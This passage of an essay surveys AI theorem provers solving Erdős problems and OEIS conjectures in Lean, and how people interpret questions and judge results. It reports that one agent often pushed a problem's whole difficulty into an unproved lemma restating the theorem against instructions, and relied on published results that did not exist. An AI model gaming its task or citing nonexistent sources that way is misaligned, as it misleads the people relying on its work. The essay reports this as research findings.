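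Of the provers discussed here, AlphaProof is the most tightly limited to acting in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran its tree search alone on the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, and it solved none. The test didn't include AlphaProof's test-time reinforcement learning, which might have done better. The simpler agent solved all nine with a large version of Gemini but none with smaller versions, so the strength of the general model mattered a great deal.

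### Deciding what the question means

People also directed the work by interpreting the questions. Problem 728 was vaguely worded, and Aristotle's first proof, announced on 4 January 2026, settled only one reading. Forum users agreed on the reading Erdős had probably intended and classed the proof as a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend Aristotle's argument, and Aristotle produced the full proof by 6 January. Barreto gave the systems no mathematical hint, but without the forum's decision he would have had no reason to run them again.

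Tsoukalas and colleagues had a similar experience with a question from the mathematician Ben Green about whether two families of functions are the same. Their agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then found a candidate counterexample, people stated it in Lean, and the agent proved it correct.

The same agent improved a guarantee about how fast an optimisation method converges. People had allowed the agent to change the method's step schedule, and it found a new schedule together with the proof. This is more than proving a fixed theorem, but the schedule was the only part of the method it could change.

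*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind test in which only 6.5% of 200 proposed solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and argues that complete Lean proofs fix this. Such proofs rule out faulty arguments, but they can still answer a misreading of the question.

### How far a bounded attempt goes

All these runs had a fixed task and ended, and some produced new theorems. Useful mathematical research therefore doesn't require a system with lasting goals. But AlphaProof Nexus solved only about 2.5% of the Erdős problems and 9% of the OEIS conjectures it attempted.

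More searching may not fix the agent's failures. It often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, even when instructed not to. Other attempts relied on supposedly published results that did not exist. Aristotle also struggled with longer tasks. LeanMarathon's developers report that Aristotle, a rival system, failed to formalise two research papers after tens of hours. One of the papers in their tests took LeanMarathon 8,513 lines of Lean.

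An agent with limited time can still have a wide range of actions available. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests agents on conjectures, with a limit of 72 hours and usually $50 or $200 for each attempt. These agents have a command line and a tool that shows their remaining budget, while AlphaProof has neither. The agents' successes are evidence that short runs can be enough for research, but not that a prover confined to Lean could do the same work.

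### Who finds the result interesting

A checked proof may still be hard to learn from. Nathanson studied Aristotle's arguments, questioned the system through its chat interface and then wrote new proofs for the paper. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found a similar problem in OpenAI's collection of Lean proofs, where intermediate claims made 40% of the proofs longer than they would have been without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

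Specialists also work out how a new result relates to known ones. After the AI proof of problem 728, the mathematician Carl Pomerance replied that a similar theorem should follow by modifying an earlier argument of his, and he soon published a slightly stronger version. The AI proof was new, but its method was close to existing work.

Programs can propose questions too. In 1996, the conjecture-making program Graffiti posed a conjecture about graphs that AlphaProof Nexus later proved. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest connecting such programs to provers, and neither kind of program would need aims beyond its own task. But Lean can't be used to determine which of the resulting theorems matter. If a general model made that judgment for AI safety research, it would have the kind of influence that Bob warned Alice about.
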